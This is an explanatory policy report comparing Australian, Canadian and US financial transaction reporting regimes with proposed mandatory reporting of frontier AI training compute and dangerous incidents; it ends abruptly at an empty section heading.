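# Financial transaction reporting as a model for mandatory reporting of frontier AI training and incidents

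## How banks report transactions, and what an AI counterpart would report

Financial transaction reporting is the system under which banks and other businesses that handle money report their customers' dealings to a government agency called a financial intelligence unit (FIU). A firm that is legally required to report is called a reporting entity. The FIU stores the reports, searches them for signs of crime and passes what it finds to police, tax and security bodies. Governments built these systems mainly to combat money laundering, which disguises criminal proceeds as honest income, and later extended them to terrorist financing. Most countries have an FIU. The Egmont Group, the network through which FIUs help one another, has 182 members, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the American FIU.

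Lawmakers and researchers have proposed a similar system for artificial intelligence, in which companies that train the most powerful AI models, or rent out the chips used to train them, would report to a public agency. Whether finance is a good example to follow depends heavily on which part of finance is meant. Australia and the United States run two of the best-documented systems, and there is a basic difference in what they collect.

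### The laws and the agencies

The American system is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which is meant to make financial institutions "maintain appropriate records and file certain reports", according to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). Congress widened the Act in 2001, through the USA PATRIOT Act, and again in 2020. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the Act as its main federal regulator and is also the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU). A 1996 rule gave banks a single form, filing point and database for reports of suspicious activity. About 335,000 institutions and other filers now send reports under the Act.

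Australia began later, with a 1988 statute first called the Cash Transaction Reports Act. It required banks and other cash dealers to report large cash transactions and suspicious ones, and created the agency that became the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC). The Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 took over most of these duties and added duties to identify customers, monitor them and manage the risk they pose. AUSTRAC, like FinCEN, both regulates the firms that report and analyses their reports. AUSTRAC (2025) counted 19,374 reporting entities in the year to June 2025. The number was about to grow because Parliament had extended the law to lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and dealers in precious metals, whose reporting duties began on 1 July 2026.

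### One suspicious transfer, from alert to investigator

AUSTRAC's guidance for reporting entities includes an example of how a report comes about. A money transfer company uses software to check customers' payments against patterns associated with crime. The software flags a customer who has sent five payments in three months to one person abroad, each between $50 and $250 and described as "family support". The destination country has a high risk of child exploitation, and small payments to such countries can be a sign of it.

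At this point the company has only an alert, which an analyst reviews. Staff contact the customer, who says the payments support relatives overseas. The analyst then checks the customer's past transactions and searches the internet, including social media. The customer has not made payments of this type before, but did once send money to someone in another country with the same risk. The analyst finds no connection on social media between the customer, the supposed family and either country. The company's compliance officer concludes that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion and files a report with AUSTRAC within three business days.

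"Reasonable grounds" is an objective test. A reasonable person with similar training would have to form the same suspicion from the same material. The test does not require certainty that a crime has occurred.

American banks go through much the same stages, which involve considerable judgement according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the FFIEC's guidance for bank examiners. (The FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators coordinate their examinations.) An inheritance or a house sale can set off the software just as laundering can. Staff research the alert, then pass their findings to a person or committee with authority to decide whether to report the activity. The FFIEC calls that decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank has no duty to establish what crime, if any, lies behind the activity, which is a matter for law enforcement.

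The US federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, forbids a bank to tell a customer about a report and protects the bank from liability to the customer for making it. Australia makes it a crime to disclose a report if doing so could reasonably prejudice an investigation. Neither country requires a firm to drop a customer it has reported, and American police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can watch it.

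Once filed, the report goes into the FIU's database, where an investigator may find it by searching for a name. In 2024–25, 4,801 users in 42 Australian agencies had access to AUSTRAC's data and ran more than 10 million searches. AUSTRAC's analysts may also have used the report in one of the 507 intelligence products they issued that year. In the United States, 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database directly, and teams of investigators in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to read new filings and assign leads.

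Of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a filing, while almost 89% had at least one filing on the main subject (IRS, 2026). For this agency, then, filings more often add to an existing case than start a new one.

### Three kinds of report

The money transfer company in AUSTRAC's example filed a *suspicion report* (a SAR in the United States, an SMR in Australia), which means someone looked at the facts and thought something was wrong. A *threshold report* requires no such judgment. If a shop owner deposits A$12,000 in banknotes, the bank reports the deposit because of its size, even if the shop takes that much every week. An *all-transfer report* is required whatever the amount. In another AUSTRAC example, a woman asks a remittance firm to send A$5,000 to her brother in Vietnam, and the firm must report the instruction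 even though the sum is modest and nothing about it is odd. Australia calls this an international funds transfer instruction (IFTI) report.

| Kind of report | Australia: trigger and deadline | United States: trigger and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Reasonable grounds for suspicion, no minimum amount. 24 hours for terrorism financing, otherwise 3 business days | For banks, suspicion about $5,000 or more. 30 calendar days, or up to 60 if the bank has no suspect |
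| Threshold | Cash of A$10,000 or more. 10 business days | Cash of more than $10,000 in a day. 15 days |
| All-transfer | Any instruction to move money into or out of the country. 10 business days | None |

The Australian triggers and deadlines come from AUSTRAC's summary of reporting duties, and the American cash rule comes from eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* and *Filing of reports*. The American amounts may change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds for both suspicion and cash reports, and some allowance for how long a bank has known the customer.

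The deadlines are less comparable than they look because they run from different events. The deadline for a threshold report runs from the transaction, so anyone can check afterwards whether the bank was late. For a suspicion report, it runs from when the firm forms its suspicion. The FFIEC tells examiners that the 30 days begin only once the bank has reviewed a transaction and judged it suspicious, not when software flags it. The review must take no more than a "reasonable period of time", which varies with the case. Weeks can therefore pass between the event and the report without a breach of the deadline.

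AUSTRAC's five small payments also show how much the choice of report matters. In Australia each payment would have produced an all-transfer report within ten business days, naming the sender and recipient, whether or not the firm suspected anything. The suspicion report then gave AUSTRAC a reason to look at them. In the United States the same payments, at most $1,250 in total, would have fallen below the threshold at which a bank must report a suspicion, and below the lower threshold of $2,000 for money transfer firms. Unless the firm had reported them voluntarily, FinCEN would probably have received nothing.

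People who propose an "AUSTRAC or FinCEN for AI" often treat the two agencies as interchangeable, and on this point they are not. AUSTRAC collects every international transfer instruction, of any value. FinCEN collects suspicion reports and large cash reports, but no general feed of cross-border transfers. Its annual summary lists five types of report:

- suspicion reports (4.8 million in fiscal 2025)
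- cash reports from financial institutions (21.5 million)
- reports from other businesses that receive more than $10,000 in cash (420,400)
- declarations of cash and similar instruments that people carry or ship across the border (132,400)
- Americans' declarations of their own foreign accounts (1.8 million)

An ordinary wire transfer from Chicago to Hanoi appears in none of them unless someone finds it suspicious.

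American banks keep their own records of transfers of $3,000 or more, which is probably one source of the confusion. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed in 2020 to lower that limit to $250 for cross-border transfers, then withdrew the plan in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reported. That proposal also concerned records in the banks' files, which investigators have to request. Under one procedure, FinCEN circulates the names of suspects and banks check whether they hold accounts or transactions for them. FinCEN made 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025 and got 64,259 positive responses. A designer of AI reporting could likewise leave the data with the companies and ask for it when needed.

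### The AI terms

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Developers have computers adjust the parameters in many small steps, using example data, until the outputs improve, rather than choosing them by hand. A *training run* is one such process from start to finish. For the largest models, it uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, for weeks or months.

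*Compute* is the amount of calculation this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that can have a fractional part. FLOP measure work done, as a water meter measures litres, while a chip's speed is a rate in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb for training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters, all of them in use on every token, and 30 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly what a good data-centre chip of 2023 could manage, 100,000 chips would finish the run in 26 days.

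*Deployment* is putting the finished model to use, whether by selling access to the public or by giving it to the company's own staff. It also uses compute, because the model must perform calculations to produce each answer. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so several laws use training compute as a stand-in. California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the example here.

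### Where the analogy fits

A *compute provider* is a company that rents out or operates the chips used to train and run models.

| In finance | In AI | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Compute provider | Well, where the developer rents its chips |
| Customer | Developer | **Worst of the five.** A bank reports on its customer; a developer mostly reports on itself |
| Transaction | Chip use | Fairly well. Both can be metered, but a training run lasts weeks |
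| Suspicion | Dangerous capability | Loosely. A capability is not an offence, and finding it takes tests |
| FIU | AI agency | Well in function, though the AI agency has fewer obvious investigators to serve |

The customer's row needs more than a change of names, because much of the law on suspicion reports assumes that the firm is writing about somebody else. Secrecy rules keep the suspect from learning of the report, and legal immunity protects the bank from lawsuits by an aggrieved customer. A developer that reports a dangerous event is describing its own model, staff and possibly carelessness. It has no suspect to hide the report from, and it fears the reaction of regulators and anyone the event harmed. Copying the bank rules word for word would give the developer protections it hardly needs and leave out ones it might want.

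Financial reporting also includes self-reports, though discussions of the analogy seldom mention them. Travellers declare their cash at the border, and Americans declare their foreign accounts. Australian reporting entities report annually on how they met their obligations. A US bank must report a crime by one of its insiders, whatever the amount. These are closer precedents for an AI developer's report than a bank's suspicion report on a customer is.

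A compute provider that rents chips to a developer is much more like a bank. It knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long, though it may know little about what the customer is doing with them. Banks have the same problem, and they judge transactions against what they know of the customer. AUSTRAC's second worked example concerns a student with a casual job in hospitality whose dormant account received 12 cash deposits in a month, all just under the reporting threshold (splitting sums in this way is called structuring). The deposits looked wrong for a student with a casual job. A cloud company could reason similarly about an unknown firm with no visible funding that wants 20,000 chips.

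But some of the largest developers, including Google, train models in their own data centres. The computing provider, which is the bank's counterpart, and the customer are then the same company, so no outsider is in a position to report.

The match in the suspicion row is loose for a different reason. A bank's suspicion concerns conduct that criminal law already defines, and compliance staff have decades of cases to learn from. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen breaks no law by itself and does not show up in records of chip use, so the developer has to look for it. Developers and officials also have much less shared experience of which findings should alarm them, so a test like AUSTRAC's "reasonable person" with similar training would have a weaker basis.

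### Two proposals to judge separately

Proposals for AI reporting combine two schemes that have different financial ancestors.

Under *routine compute reporting*, a compute provider or developer would file a report whenever a training run, or a customer's use of chips, passed a set amount of compute, even if nobody suspected a problem. This is a threshold report, and removing the minimum would make it an all-transfer report. It requires a threshold set in law and a reliable way to measure compute. The agency would learn who is training large models, where and when, but almost nothing about whether any of them is dangerous.

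Under *dangerous-event reporting*, a developer would file when something harmful happened or nearly did, such as when a thief copied a model, staff lost control of one, or a test showed that one could give serious help with a weapon. SB 53 already requires reports of what it calls critical safety incidents. The financial counterpart is the suspicion report, which also depends on someone's judgement and also leaves it uncertain when the filing deadline starts to run.

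A government could adopt either scheme alone, and the financial evidence might favour one and count against the other. But the two schemes support each other. AUSTRAC can read a suspicion report alongside the same customer's transfers, and it has a list of the firms that should report. An AI agency that received only event reports would have trouble distinguishing a developer that had no incidents from one that did not report its incidents, and it might not know that some developers existed.

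## Choosing between every transaction and only some: Australia, Canada and the United States

Between 1992 and 2002, Australia, the United States and Canada each decided how much of the money crossing their borders to monitor. They had much the same purpose, but each made a different choice.

Australia has collected all-transfer reports since 1992. Canada has collected threshold reports since 2002. A Canadian bank tells FINTRAC, the country's FIU, about any international transfer of C$10,000 or more, and adds together a customer's smaller transfers within 24 hours so that splitting a payment does not hide it. The United States chose in 1995 to leave the information with the banks, which keep a record of each transfer of US$3,000 or more, domestic or foreign, and hand it over when an official with the legal power asks for it. The record includes the sender's name and address, the amount, the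 date, the recipient's bank and whatever the payment order gives about the recipient, according to the Federal Register (2010).

The table applies the three rules to the same payments, in each country's own dollars.

| Payment abroad | Australia | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five payments of $50 to $250 over three months | Five reports | No report | No report, and no duty to keep a record |
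| One payment of $5,000 to a relative | Report | No report | Record at the bank |
| One payment of $25,000 to a supplier | Report | Report | Record at the bank |

In all three countries, a firm that found one of these payments suspicious could still file a suspicion report. The rules differ for payments that nobody suspects at the time.

### Which firm reports, and how much arrives

An international payment often passes through several firms, so the law also has to say which of them reports it. Suppose a customer of a small credit union sends money to Vietnam. The credit union has no link to a Vietnamese bank, so it passes the instruction to a large Australian bank that has one. Australia put the reporting duty on the last domestic institution to handle an outgoing payment and the first to handle an incoming one, so here the large bank reports. This keeps the number of reporting firms small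 and avoids two reports on one payment, but the large bank has never met the customer.

FinCEN's staff studied the Australian and Canadian systems when Congress asked whether the United States could build a similar one. Its *Feasibility of a Cross-Border Electronic Funds Transfer Reporting System* (2006) put the Australian volume at 9 to 10 million reports a year, with four banks filing about 80% of them, and estimated 350 to 500 million a year for the United States. FinCEN was then receiving a little over 15 million forms of all kinds a year, so the new reports would have multiplied its intake more than twentyfold.

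Australia has since reached roughly that volume. AUSTRAC's *Agency brief 2025* (2025), written for an incoming minister, gives figures for three years, and the agency's 2024–25 annual report adds a fourth.

| Year to June | IFTI reports | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 175,045,094 | |
| 2023 | 190,312,191 | +9% |
| 2024 | 396,329,396 | +108% |
| 2025 | 232,154,349 | −41% |

In its busiest year AUSTRAC therefore received as many transfer reports as FinCEN had expected for the whole United States, with a staff of about 700 who also regulate the industry. IFTI reports made up 99% of everything AUSTRAC received in 2024–25. Volume alone does not make such a system impossible to run, though this does not show whether anyone can make good use of the reports.

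The 41% fall followed a surge in 2023–24, when reports rose by 108%, or roughly 185 million. Without that year, the series rises smoothly, by about 9% in the first year and then by about 10% a year, so it is the surge that needs explaining. AUSTRAC (2024) reported the increase in its review of that year without giving a reason, and AUSTRAC did the same with the fall a year later.

One possible explanation is a backlog. AUSTRAC counts reports in the year it receives them, so a firm that files years of missed reports at once inflates that year's total. Large backlogs do occur. The bank Westpac's record settlement with AUSTRAC covered more than 19.5 million late or missing IFTI reports, according to Thomson Reuters' *PayPal battens down hatches, as AUSTRAC lines up next targets*. PayPal's Australian company was repairing its own IFTI reporting around the time of the increase. It gave AUSTRAC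 a legally binding undertaking in March 2023 and said in May 2025 that it had finished, according to AUSTRAC's *PayPal's enforceable undertaking finalised*. PayPal handles many small payments, which would help to account for such a large number of reports. But only the timing connects PayPal to the increase, and its backlog would have to be more than nine times Westpac's. A large firm that changed how it splits or batches its reports could also have produced the increase.

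The surge seems to have passed. In February 2026, AUSTRAC (2026) said it was receiving over half a million reports a day, compared with more than a million a day in 2023–24.

An AI agency that collected a report on every use of chips should expect the same problem with its totals. If one cloud company switched from monthly to hourly records of each customer's use, the number of reports would rise several hundredfold even if the amount of training stayed the same. The agency would do better to track the amount of compute reported than the number of reports.

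### Australia's planned replacement

Australia is changing who reports, but every transfer must still be reported. Amendments passed in 2024 replace IFTI reports with international value transfer service (IVTS) reports, which cover transfers of virtual assets, such as cryptocurrency, as well as money. *AML/CTF Reforms* (Hamman, Lockhart and colleagues, 2025) explains that the amendments also move the duty to report to the firm closest to the Australian customer. In the earlier example, the credit union would report instead of the large bank.

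Bright Law's *AML/CTF update June 2026* (2026) describes transitional rules that delay the new system and keep the old one running. Firms that were already filing IFTI reports on 30 March 2026 will keep filing them until they move to the new system, which AUSTRAC says will happen on 31 March 2029 or later.

The old rule put the reporting duty on the firm with the best view of the payment leaving the country, and the new one puts it on the firm that knows who is paying. The same choice arises with rented compute. A developer may rent chips from a reseller, which leases them from the company that runs the data centre. The data-centre company can measure how heavily the chips are used and for how long, but its customer is the reseller. The reseller holds the developer's name and payment details but may have no measurements. A rule that put the duty on the data-centre company alone would produce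 accurate figures on chip use by developers the company could not identify. Australia's first rule had a similar weakness. After three decades Parliament has decided to change it, but the new rule also covers smaller firms, which must now build their own reporting systems.

### The American attempt to collect transfers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tried for several years to move from requiring banks to keep records to requiring them to file reports. The commission that investigated the attacks estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, of which about $130,000 arrived by electronic transfer from supporters overseas. Banks had filed no suspicion reports on the hijackers' transactions, and the commission did not think they had missed anything obvious, since the sums were small and the payments looked ordinary.

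In the Federal Register, FinCEN drew a narrower point from the same facts. Several of the transfers were above $3,000, so the banks had to keep records of them, but nobody with a reason to look at those records was doing so. In each of these cases, the sender or recipient was either already under investigation or someone the agencies could have recognised as a person of interest if they had shared what they knew. This is the best argument for collecting every transfer, because an agency with a list of names may see the significance of a payment that means nothing to the bank. But the argument relies on hindsight, and FinCEN accepted that no single provision of the law that followed would have prevented the attacks.

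That law was the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Its section 6302 told the Treasury to require reports of certain cross-border transfers within three years, but with several conditions:

- The Secretary of the Treasury first had to find that the reports were "reasonably necessary" to fight money laundering and terrorist financing.
- The Treasury had to send Congress a study of whether the scheme was feasible.
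- The Secretary had to certify that FinCEN had systems able to receive, protect and use the data.
- The reports could ask for no more than banks already had to record, unless the Treasury and the Federal Reserve's board jointly decided otherwise.

FinCEN completed the feasibility study in October 2006 and concluded that the system was feasible but could not be ready by the December 2007 deadline. The work would take about three and a half years and cost the government roughly $32.6 million. FinCEN recommended keeping the $3,000 threshold, applying it to each payment separately rather than adding payments together as Canada does, and requiring reports only from institutions that deal directly with foreign ones.

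FinCEN also had doubts that a larger budget would not have resolved. It questioned whether the government could use so much data effectively, and it worried that reporting might drive business away from the dollar, with foreign firms settling in euros or clearing dollar payments outside the United States. Australia and Canada had less reason to worry about this because few foreigners rely on their currencies to pay one another. FinCEN therefore proposed to build the system in stages, so that it could change or stop the project before it or the banks had spent much.

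The second study began in October 2007 and examined the reports' cost to the industry and their usefulness to investigators. FinCEN's *Implications and Benefits of Cross-Border Funds Transmittal Reporting* (2009) drew on a survey of 279 financial institutions, of which 81 replied. Because most did not reply, the results may lean towards firms with strong views or large compliance departments.

To assess the benefits, FinCEN used its existing powers over bank records to obtain a limited sample of transfers from several large institutions. It compared three months of these transfers with its own case files and found hundreds of instances in which a transfer matched an existing case or pointed to a further lead. This shows that the data contained relevant payments, but not how much they would have helped, since a match may only repeat what the investigator already knew. The number of matches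 is also hard to interpret without the number of transfers searched. FinCEN's analysts also concluded that the fields banks already recorded were enough for this work, and that including transfers below $3,000 would add significantly to it.

The study compared the costs of two ways of collecting the same reports. Under the first, each firm would build its own link to FinCEN. Under the second, banks would let SWIFT, the network that carries most of their international payment messages, report for them, and smaller money transfer firms would type their reports into a form that FinCEN supplied. The table shows the average cost per firm.

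| Type of firm (number) | Own system: set-up | Own system: yearly | Shared system: set-up | Shared system: yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks (5) | $249,787 | $82,409 | $0 | $93,503 |
| Medium banks (92) | $249,787 | $82,409 | $0 | $20,101 |
| Small banks (150) | $61,875 | $59,526 | $0 | $6,753 |
| Large money transfer firms (6) | $250,006 | $51,934 | $250,006 | $51,934 |
| Other money transfer firms (693) | $0 | $60,000 | $64 | $395 |

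Across all firms, the first method would cost about $59 million a year and the second about $4 million. The small and medium money transfer firms would have paid about 70% of the $59 million. The second method is cheaper partly because it shifts some of the cost to FinCEN, which did not publish its own share. FinCEN also called all the figures rough. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that how reports are collected can affect the total cost more than how many there are.

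SWIFT could play this role because most of the messages already passed through it in a standard form. AI has no real equivalent. A few large cloud companies come closest because they meter chip use for many customers, but each sees only its own customers and measures use in its own way. Collecting reports from them would probably still be much cheaper than collecting from every company that rents chips.

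### The 2010 proposal and what became of it

The rule FinCEN proposed on 30 September 2010 went further than the 2006 study had recommended, because it would have required banks to report cross-border transfers of any size. Every bank would also have sent FinCEN an annual list of the taxpayer identification numbers of account holders who had made or received such a transfer.

Firms that answered the 2009 survey were significantly worried about customer privacy, and particularly about how easily law enforcement might get the data. Under the existing rule, an agency generally needs a subpoena, a warrant or similar authority, and has to go to a particular bank. Once the transfers are in a government database, the agency can search everyone's at once, and nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong. FinCEN proposed to limit access to financial specialists who needed the information. That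 would address the fear of careless or excessive searching, but not the objection to the government holding the records at all, which was made stronger because the rule had no minimum amount and was joined to a list of taxpayer numbers.

FinCEN never issued a final rule. The statute required one only if the Secretary found the reports reasonably necessary, so the proposal could lapse in practice without Congress repealing anything. The 2007 deadline has gone unmet for nineteen years.

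That left the $3,000 record-keeping rule, and attempts to extend it have also failed. A 2020 plan to lower the limit to $250 for cross-border transfers would have affected only the records banks keep themselves, but FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew it in November 2026, EconoTimes reported. The limit is therefore the same as in 1995, although inflation has since cut the real value of $3,000 by more than half. It is also well above the $1,000 that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, suggested as a minimum in 2008.

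### Why reporting everything can cost less than choosing

FinCEN moved from a $3,000 threshold to none, although cost was among the main objections. In the 2009 study, some industry representatives had recommended reporting every transfer to reduce costs, while others expected it to raise them.

Australia's charges help show how the first group could be right. AUSTRAC recovers most of its running costs through a levy on the firms it regulates, based partly on the reports they file. It charges A$0.014 for each threshold or IFTI report, plus a very small percentage of the money involved. For a A$5,000 transfer, the two charges together come to about four cents, or a little over five for the firms that report the largest totals.

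If a bank filed ten million IFTI reports a year and a new threshold let it drop nine million of them, it would save A$126,000 in per-report charges. It would save little on the percentage charge, because the dropped transfers would be small. To drop those reports, the bank would have to build and maintain a filter that converts foreign currencies at the correct rate for the correct day. If the law adds together payments made close in time, the filter must also identify payments from the same customer, even when they go through different branches or under differently spelled names. Staff must test the filter whenever the bank changes its payment software, and the regulator may penalise the bank for any report the filter wrongly omits. A bank that reports everything copies messages it already produces and has far fewer decisions to get wrong.

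The argument depends on firms automating their reports. AUSTRAC suggests that large businesses use a program to extract the data and send it as a single file, so an extra report costs them almost nothing beyond the levy. A small money transfer firm that types in each report needs staff time for every one, so a threshold that removes most of its reports saves it a lot of work. This is probably why the American firms disagreed.

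The levy also gives firms a financial reason not to over-report, though the charge is too small for them to care about. The Minister for Home Affairs' *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2025) states that the charge applies even to a report the law did not require. Suspicion reports are free, which is sensible because charging for them would give firms a reason not to file them. For the same reason, it would make sense for an AI agency funded by its industry not to charge developers for reporting dangerous events.

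For compute, reporting everything is cheap only for some kinds of information. Cloud companies already meter chips to bill for them, and could probably forward the account, the type and number of chips and the hours used at low cost. But billing data does not identify a training run. A customer may use one account to train a model, test another and answer users' questions in the same week, or may spread one run across several accounts. If the law requires reports on training runs, the provider has to sort its customers' activity, and so bears a cost that banks avoid by reporting everything. Customers also have more at stake than in most bank transfers, because a competitor, or a foreign government that breaks into the database, may learn from detailed figures on chip use when a company is training its next model and how large it will be.

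### Records kept and produced on request

A designer might deliberately choose the American arrangement for its advantages, even though it looks like what was left after reporting failed. The government holds less information, so less can be stolen or misused. Firms pay only when they have to answer a request, and in the 2009 survey they expected reporting to cost them more than answering subpoenas did.

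Leaving records at banks limits what investigators can do with them. The 2006 study divided the uses of transfer reports into research on known subjects, matching against other data sets, and link analysis, which traces connections between people through the payments among them. Records held at banks work reasonably well for research on known subjects, because an investigator who has a name can ask about it. They work badly for matching and link analysis, which require many firms' records in one place before anyone knows which names matter. Even for research on known subjects, the Federal Register describes agencies requesting records in "ad hoc and sometimes inconsistent and overlapping ways".

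The case for collecting every record is somewhat weaker for AI. Money launderers are numerous and hidden, and agencies collect transfers largely to find the ones they don't know about. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and most of them announce it, so an agency can ask about most developers by name. It could not ask about a developer that had escaped its notice, but a short report from compute providers identifying each very large customer would mostly solve that problem, and the detailed logs could stay with the providers.

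The record-keeping option also assumes that the firm holding the records has no strong reason to get rid of them. A bank seldom cares whether an investigator learns about a customer's transfer. But a developer that trains in its own data centre would be keeping records about itself, and after an accident it might not want anyone to read them. A rule for such developers would need to specify in advance what they log and how long they keep it, and would probably need to require them to give a copy to someone else.

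A duty to keep records can also be a first step toward a reporting system. Banks already had to hold the data and produce it on request, so FinCEN could obtain its three-month sample and test what a full reporting system might find before asking anyone to build one. An AI agency could likewise require the largest compute providers to keep usage records in a common format. It could then draw a few months of those records and check whether they revealed a large training run it did not already know about. If they did not, the agency would have learned this before requiring a full reporting system.

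## Setting a compute level that triggers a report

A bank can tell whether a cash deposit has reached A$10,000 by counting the notes. The compute used in a training run is harder to calculate, so a law with a compute threshold also has to specify how to estimate the total, who makes the estimate and what period it covers.

Either the developer or the compute provider could file the report. The developer can add up the compute used in the whole run, wherever it takes place, whereas a provider sees only the chips it rents out.

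### From chip-hours to operations

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. The conversion to compute is

compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × useful operations per second per chip.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the figure used earlier for a good 2023 chip. The table also includes some lower thresholds and uses an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

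| Threshold (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Time on 100,000 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 69,000 | 42 minutes | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 7 hours | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 3 days | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 29 days | $139 million |

The provider knows the chip-hours exactly but has to guess how many useful operations the chips performed. A chip of this kind has a rated peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it runs well below that in practice because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. If the law required providers to use the rated peak, the provider would record this run as reaching 10²⁶ operations after 12 days instead of 29. That would do little harm if every provider followed the same rule, but the agency would need to know why the provider's total was about two and a half times the developer's.

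The period over which compute is counted matters more. A company that uses 100,000 chips only to answer its users' questions also passes 10²⁶ operations every 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take under ten months, and with 1,000 about eight years. If the total ran with no time limit, every steady customer would eventually pass the threshold, so the law needs either a fixed period or some way to tell training from other work.

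### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes such a scheme for the United States, based on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. The scheme would show the government who was building frontier models. It would also help close a gap in export controls, since a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them.

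Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at roughly the compute used for the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, so that it would cover only a handful of models. Providers would calculate each customer's total compute from chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They would finish their identity checks before the customer crossed it, and cut off any customer that reached it unchecked. Egan and Heim thought providers would rarely be surprised by a customer crossing the threshold, because orders for thousands of chips usually go through a sales team and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

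The checks resemble those for a company opening a bank account. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and board members. It would identify the beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and record their nationality, home address and identity number. It would verify these details against government registries, and ask what the compute was for and whether the customer would sublet it. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it would only run models.

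Crossing the threshold would not by itself produce a report to the government. The provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim's suggested signs include:

- a place on a sanctions or export-control list
- strong ties to a country of concern, such as its directors' affiliations or large flows of data to or from the country
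- an unclear source of funding
- a request for much more compute than today's leading models typically need

The last of these would apply to any leading developer about to train a model larger than all previous ones, but the others would leave out most American developers. The scheme therefore sets a threshold for checks and record-keeping, then adds something close to a suspicion report. An agency that wanted a list of everyone training large models would also need reports triggered by the threshold alone, or the right to ask for the providers' records.

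From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim concluded from banking that an AI regulator should be willing to impose substantial penalties early, and might pay rewards to employees who report violations.

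They also worried about shell companies, and hoped these would be harder to use once American companies had to declare their owners, a requirement due to begin in January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of that help.

They were more optimistic about cost. They cited an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, but expected their own scheme to burden only a few large providers. This seems right for the identity checks, because a provider might have only a few dozen customers above a threshold this high, while banks have to check millions.

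### What governments have tried

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 put the duty mainly on developers. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies using, or planning to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The reports were to cover the training, the protection of the finished model against theft and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, about the rated peak of 100,000 of the 2023 chips.

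The Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024. The first, in January, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any that trained a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The second, in September, would have required developers and cluster owners to report quarterly on their current activities and their plans for the next six months. The department expected the second rule to apply to no more than 15 companies.

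Both were still proposals on 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, which the quarterly reports were meant to carry out. The cloud proposal has another legal basis, an order on malicious cyber activity that Trump signed in January 2021 and that Egan and Heim had suggested using for their scheme. An administration that wanted cloud providers to identify their customers could therefore revive the proposal without a new order.

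The European Union's reporting duty, set by its AI Act, has been in force since August 2025. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. The developer may contest the label but must still notify the Commission. The Act lets the Commission fine developers of such models from August 2026.

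| Measure | Who files | Trigger | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce's cloud proposal (January 2024) | Cloud companies | Foreign customer training a large model | Still a proposal when the order fell |
| Commerce's quarterly proposal (September 2024) | Developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a large cluster | Lost the order behind it |
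| EU AI Act | Developers | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |

In the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which used compute thresholds to control exports. The rule required a licence for closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It also required advance notice of some large chip shipments, according to JD Supra. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

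### Chips rented from abroad

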